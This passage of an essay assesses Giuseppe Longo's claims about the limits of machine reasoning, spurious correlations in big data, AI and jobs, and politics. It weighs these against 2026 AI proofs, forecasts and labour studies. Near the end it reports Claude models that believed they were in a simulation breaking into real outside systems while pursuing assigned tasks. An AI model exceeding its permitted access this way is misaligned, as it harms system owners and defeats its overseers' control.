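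Longo anticipated this reply in a footnote to the 1999 essay. He objected that the proof uses a set no program can compute, and so goes beyond mechanical deduction. But a program can check a proof about a set without computing the set, just as a mathematician can. He also objected that the proof raises the question of whether set theory is consistent, which only a still stronger theory can prove, and so on without end. That is true, but people are in the same position. Longo himself says that the only foundation he can give for the mathematical use of infinity is a long and solid practice. If that is a good enough reason for a mathematician to trust the axioms, a machine can start from the same ones.

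So incompleteness does not distinguish people from machines, but it does support Longo's more general claim that no fixed list of axioms can be the whole of mathematics, since someone has to decide which new principles to accept. Logic doesn't determine whether a human has to make that decision.

### The results of 2026

Longo made these claims between 1999 and 2025. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and it can grow faster than he thought. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

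By July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps that move points around by polynomial formulas, such as the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. For this map it is always 1, and another polynomial map, which takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²), undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original. A single map with a nonzero constant determinant refutes this if, for instance, it sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

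On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had known a linear-time method, meaning its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. They had been looking for a linear-time method that did not. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers had verified, simplified and clarified the work.

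Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it is zero only where the real part of s is ½. The conjecture implies that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, as randomly scattered as they could be. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

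The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct the next day. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) confirmed that it was also correct.

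These results show that the limits Longo set do not hold. Mathlib, Lean's main library, uses classical logic throughout, so an LLM that cannot handle contradiction could hardly have got far in it, and 17 million lines is a long path. The spanning tree result counts against his claim about induction. Proving that an algorithm works usually means finding a property that stays true at every step and is strong enough to give the result at the end, which is the same problem as choosing B. The machine now supplies the ideas and people check them, which reverses the division of labour Longo recommended in 1999.

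Two of the four results are counterexamples, but AI doesn't seem to be mainly good at searching for odd cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often and found that counterexamples made up a slightly smaller share of the AI results (a fifth) than of human results over the past decade (a quarter). It also found that mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 problems in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

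### New concepts, and whose problems

In 2014 Longo wrote that any relevant, difficult problem requires a new theoretical frame. Finding a linear-time method for spanning trees without random choices was difficult. If the solution needed a new idea, the machine produced it, since the three human authors say they did not. If it needed none, then a hard problem can be solved by cleverly combining old ideas, and his claim about proofs is wrong. Longo could credit Alpöge with the frame in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, but he has no one to credit for the spanning tree method.

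Longo could still say that an idea for an algorithm is not a concept on the scale of the projective point. That is reasonable, but he would have to give up the modest standard by which writing a row of numbers backwards counts as invention. A better test is whether mathematicians find uses elsewhere for a definition from one of these proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is barely two weeks old, so it is too early to tell.

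His argument about the choice of problems is stronger. All four problems came from people, and Longo has long insisted that science is not problem solving, because problems follow from a theory that someone has proposed. Nobody could ask about the zeros of Riemann's function before someone defined it. None of these four cases shows a machine proposing a theory that gave mathematicians new questions. Most mathematicians don't do that either, and they spend much of their careers on problems that others have posed.

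It can also be hard to say how much people contributed. In June 2026 a number theorist writing in Boston Review described First Proof, a set of ten research problems that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tried to solve with their models. Its organisers complained of "undisclosed human guidance" in DeepMind's entry. The essay also described a nightmare common among mathematicians, in which a million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis marks the defeat of human understanding. A proof of the hypothesis appeared five months later and was seventeen million lines long.

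Mathematicians worried about computer proofs before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that nobody can gain a personal understanding of a proof if part of it is "hidden away in a box". In 1998 Tom Hales proved that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The referees gave up after years of trying to verify the computer part, and Hales spent another eleven years on a version that a machine could check. That version settled whether the proof was correct, but not whether it helped anyone understand the result.

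Whether people understand a proof is separate from Longo's claim about invention, because a machine could invent a proof that nobody understands. But understanding matters to Longo, since for him a proof connects meanings in someone's mind. The recent cases differ in how far people have come in understanding them. The spanning tree algorithm has been simplified and explained, and Tao has written his "digestion" of the Jacobian example. A patient team could read the 76,000-line proof, but it will take time.

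Conferences have begun to require authors to show that they understand their work. The program committee of STOC, a leading meeting in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and in November 2026 the conference's public list had 1,665.

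The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 2 June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Alper and colleagues ask researchers to disclose their use of AI and to keep both credit and responsibility with people. They value proof for giving certainty and for explaining why a result is true. They point out that a formal proof can mislead if its computer-encoded statement does not match what mathematicians mean. This is less of a danger with the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement takes only a few lines in Lean and experts can check it without reading the proof.

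Unlike Longo, Alper and colleagues set no limit on what machines can prove. They are more concerned that companies will steer research towards questions that suit automation, whether or not experts think they are important, and that mathematicians will lose some of their broader understanding of the field in the process.

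## What Longo says the myth does to science, work and politics

The hope that machines will make human understanding unnecessary predates chatbots. In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired, published an essay called "The End of Theory". He wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves", and that science could advance through correlations without models or theories. He credited Google's research director, Peter Norvig, with the remark that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig answered that the remark was silly and that he had never made it.

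Longo and Cristian Calude, a computer scientist at Auckland, replied in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017). They argue that any large enough collection of data contains regularities due only to its size. They welcome data analysis as a tool and object only to the idea that it can replace theory.

### Patterns that come from size alone

If each of the numbers from 1 to 9 is coloured red or blue, three equally spaced numbers share a colour in all 512 possible colourings. Suppose 5 is red. If 4 and 6 are both blue, then 2 must be red to keep 2, 4 and 6 from all being blue. For the same reason 8 must be red, and now 2, 5 and 8 are all red. If instead 4 is red, then 3 and 6 must be blue, so 9 must be red, so 1 and 7 must be blue, so 8 must be red, so 2 must be blue, and now 1, 2 and 3 are all blue. If 6 is red, the same steps work in mirror image. Eight numbers are not enough,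 since red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue, red contains no such triple.

Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927 that this happens with any number of colours and with equally spaced runs of any length, if the list is long enough. The colours could stand for daily rises and falls in a share price or for the results of coin tosses, so a regular run doesn't prove that a law produced it. Calude and Longo also cite a theorem by Frank Ramsey that guarantees patterns in the relations between things. Among any six people, for example, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another.

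The lists have to be very long, though. A 1968 result by Elwyn Berlekamp implies that someone could colour 90 trillion numbers in two colours without producing 42 equally spaced numbers of the same colour. Chance correlations are a bigger danger. A thousand unrelated measurements make 499,500 pairs, and if each pair has a one in twenty chance of looking connected, about 25,000 will.

Calude and Longo also claim that most correlations are spurious, meaning that they appear in a randomly generated database. The definition is odd because it can include patterns with a real cause. A shop that sells more every Saturday, for example, has an equally spaced run of high sales, which could also appear in random data. Calude and Longo argue that most long strings of 0s and 1s are random, in the sense that no program can shorten them much. For a string of 2,048 digits, the chance of shortening it by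 13.6 per cent is less than 1 in 10⁸². But this calculation assumes that every possible string is equally likely, which is not true of real data. The 13.6 per cent is the average saving in a test of ordinary compression programs, which would almost never have achieved it if the test files had been typical strings. So the mathematics shows that some meaningless patterns are unavoidable, but not that they outnumber the real ones in any real dataset.

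The usual way to weed out chance patterns is to test them on data that wasn't used to find them. Of the 25,000 lucky pairs, about 1,250 would pass a second test, about 60 would pass a third, and about three would pass a fourth.

Such tests don't reveal causes. Calude and Longo mention a survey of 56,000 students in which those who drank more had lower grades. The pattern might well hold for next year's students and help a college predict who will fail, but the college can't use it to work out whether closing the bar would raise grades, because low grades may lead students to drink. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90 per cent of GDP grew more slowly, and politicians cited the figure to argue for spending cuts. But slow growth may equally cause debt, and others could not reproduce the result.

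### Forecasting without a theory

Weather is one of the paper's examples of something hard to predict from past data alone. One method is to find a past day that closely resembles today and look at what happened next. Henri Poincaré proved that many systems eventually return close to an earlier state, but the wait can be extremely long. Suppose 100 balls start in one urn, and every second a ball picked at random switches urns. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, all equally likely in the long run, so it takes 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average for all the balls to return to the first urn. That is about three trillion times the age of the universe, and the atmosphere has many more than 100 parts.

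Yet programs that learn from past weather now forecast hurricanes very well. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to 6 September the model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days, and had predicted their strength about as well.

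The urn argument doesn't rule this out. Even if a whole day's weather never recurs, such a model can learn how the air in one place responds to conditions nearby, and similar local conditions recur often.

For someone deciding whether to evacuate a town, a better forecast is more useful than an explanation. But DeepMind's cyclone model still depends on theory, because DeepMind trained it partly on a reconstruction of past weather, which meteorologists make by combining measurements with the equations of physics. The forecast also doesn't explain why a storm turned north. Anyone who wants to know how storms will behave over seas warmer than any on record has to ask about causes, because good results on past storms don't guarantee good results in those conditions.

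Calude and Longo's historical examples support this division of labour. By about 1200, some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses from regularities in their records. Alexis Clairaut later used Newton's laws to calculate how late Halley's comet would be, which he could not have done from the old records alone. Theory also gives people reason to reject a bad correlation, such as the supposed link between the direction of a comet's tail and the emperor's chances in battle.

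### Replacement and wages

In his 2025 essay on language models, Longo argues that Anderson's myth has grown. Anderson thought science could do without theory, and enthusiasts now suggest that nobody needs to study at all. Longo says the story that machines will replace people lets employers lower wages. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo later beat Lee Sedol at Go. Longo thinks the publicity for these victories was meant to teach young people who spend their time on competitive video games that they are worthless compared with a machine and should accept any job on any terms.

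He gives no evidence that anyone intended this lesson. Lee seems to have drawn a similar one, since he retired in 2019 and said that AI was an entity that could not be defeated. But other players learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 and found that the players' decisions improved markedly after programs became superhuman, partly because they tried more new moves.

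In his talk on *Matematica e senso*, Longo grants that machines can replace people in some trades, but says the promised uses beyond games never came. His example is Watson, which he calls a cousin of AlphaGo and says a cancer centre in Houston bought and then threw away. Watson was an unrelated IBM system, known for winning a television quiz, but the centre did shelve the project after spending about $62 million on it.

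The evidence on jobs is more recent. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI, controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations remained stable, and pay hardly changed.

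This fits Longo's account only in part. He predicts lower wages, but the young workers lost jobs. The losses did come in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, rather than those where they use it mainly as a help. That distinction matters to Longo, who quotes Brynjolfsson in support of it. The study isn't an experiment, and technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom in the same years. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours up to the end of 2024.

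Machines have become much more capable since then. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), while two other leading models reached about 21 per cent.

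The best model still failed at nearly three fifths of the projects, and a freelance project with a complete brief is easier to hand over than most jobs. But replacement can no longer be called just a myth. Longo's complaint about wages doesn't depend on its being one, because an employer who can carry out a threat to replace workers is in a stronger position than one who is bluffing.

### Learning with a machine that answers

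The best way to test whether people can stop studying is to see how they do without the machine. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent. All the pupils then sat an exam without help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books and notes, while the hinting group scored about the same as the book group.

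Longo is right that a machine that just gives answers can leave people knowing less, but the harm depends on the design, and a well-designed machine can help people learn more. In a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully built AI tutor as from an active-learning class on the same material, and in less time.

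### From the singularity to the strongman

Longo believes the claim that nobody needs to study has helped a new kind of politician. He writes that people who have never read a book now lead mass movements and sweep aside the school as a place where a society builds common knowledge. They speak in short, violent phrases and want followers who don't try to understand. He adds that the richest promoters of the singularity, the predicted moment when machines become more intelligent than people, finance politicians whose shouted slogans recall Hitler.

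He names no donor or politician and gives no sums, though Elon Musk is an easily documented example. Musk has often predicted that AI will soon be smarter than any person, and he spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American elections, mostly to help Donald Trump. But Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, gave millions to Trump's opponents, so donors who are enthusiastic about AI don't all share the same politics.

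Longo asserts but does not show that the myth of intelligent machines breeds contempt for knowledge. His comparison with Hitler weakens the claim, since the Nazis burned books long before anyone expected a singularity. To support it, he would need some evidence that people who expect machines to surpass them value schooling less, or like strongmen more, than similar people who don't. The one scientist he quotes on the subject, deep learning founder Yann LeCun, said that we will have to get used to dealing with someone more intelligent than us, which is not advice to stop studying.

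His book with Jean Lassègue, *L'empire numérique*, is more measured. They treat computing as a form of alphabetic writing, in which programs are strings of characters that rewrite other strings, and they say the digital myth comes from people who mistake this writing for the world. Politically, they worry about the rule of law, and one chapter follows the path from the alphabet to laws that a machine applies. They also admit that where courts are corrupt or teachers scarce, people may have good reasons to want digital tools. In his talk, Longo expresses a more concrete fear, that methods rightly used to track every aircraft near an airport will come to be used to track every pedestrian.

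### What he proposes

Longo wants machines designed to assist the people who work with them. He argues that this raises workers' skill and therefore their pay. His example is air traffic control, where software follows dozens of aircraft at once and a well-designed interface keeps people in charge. No general method can prove every program correct, but Longo notes that developers of these systems combine several kinds of analysis to give good, though not absolute, guarantees.

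There is evidence for the first half of the argument. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their firm introduced an AI that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained most. Workers kept some of the improvement when the software was down, so they had learned something. But higher pay doesn't automatically follow, because a firm has less reason to pay for experience if a tool lets beginners do nearly as well as veterans. Longo's proposal also doesn't stop employers from choosing full automation where it is cheaper.

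### Danger from the machines themselves

Longo treats the singularity as a false promise and is concerned with what believing in it does to people. He does not take up the arguments of the many AI researchers who fear that people will build systems they cannot control, with catastrophic results. He comes closest to the subject in the talk, where he quotes the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote that a machine can go wrong but cannot rebel, because rebellion requires a deep change in the aims of behaviour.

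The argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk does not depend on AI rebelling or understanding anything. A system that is good at reaching goals can do great harm if people give it the wrong goal or if it reaches the right one by destructive means. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real outside systems, because a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. The models were recklessly pursuing tasks that people had set them, so Simondon's remark is true of them, but it isn't reassuring.

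Longo could answer that the responsibility lies with the people who build and deploy such systems. This is a natural inference from his view that machines have no aims of their own, and a misconfigured test is certainly a human mistake. That settles who is to blame, but the people responsible still have to judge how bad the next accident could be, which requires knowing what the machine can do, whether or not its words mean anything to it.

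In *Le cauchemar de Prométhée*, Longo asks how far people can transform nature without knowing the consequences. In the talk, he proposes that nobody should use a tool when the theory behind it is wrong, and he applies this rule to genetically modified crops. He doesn't extend it to AI, and suggests that with a good theory of people and machines we could understand AI as one more tool, like a club or a lathe. But nobody yet has a good theory of why a large language model does what it does, so if he applied the rule to AI as strictly as he does to crops, it might well forbid the machines he wants people to work with.
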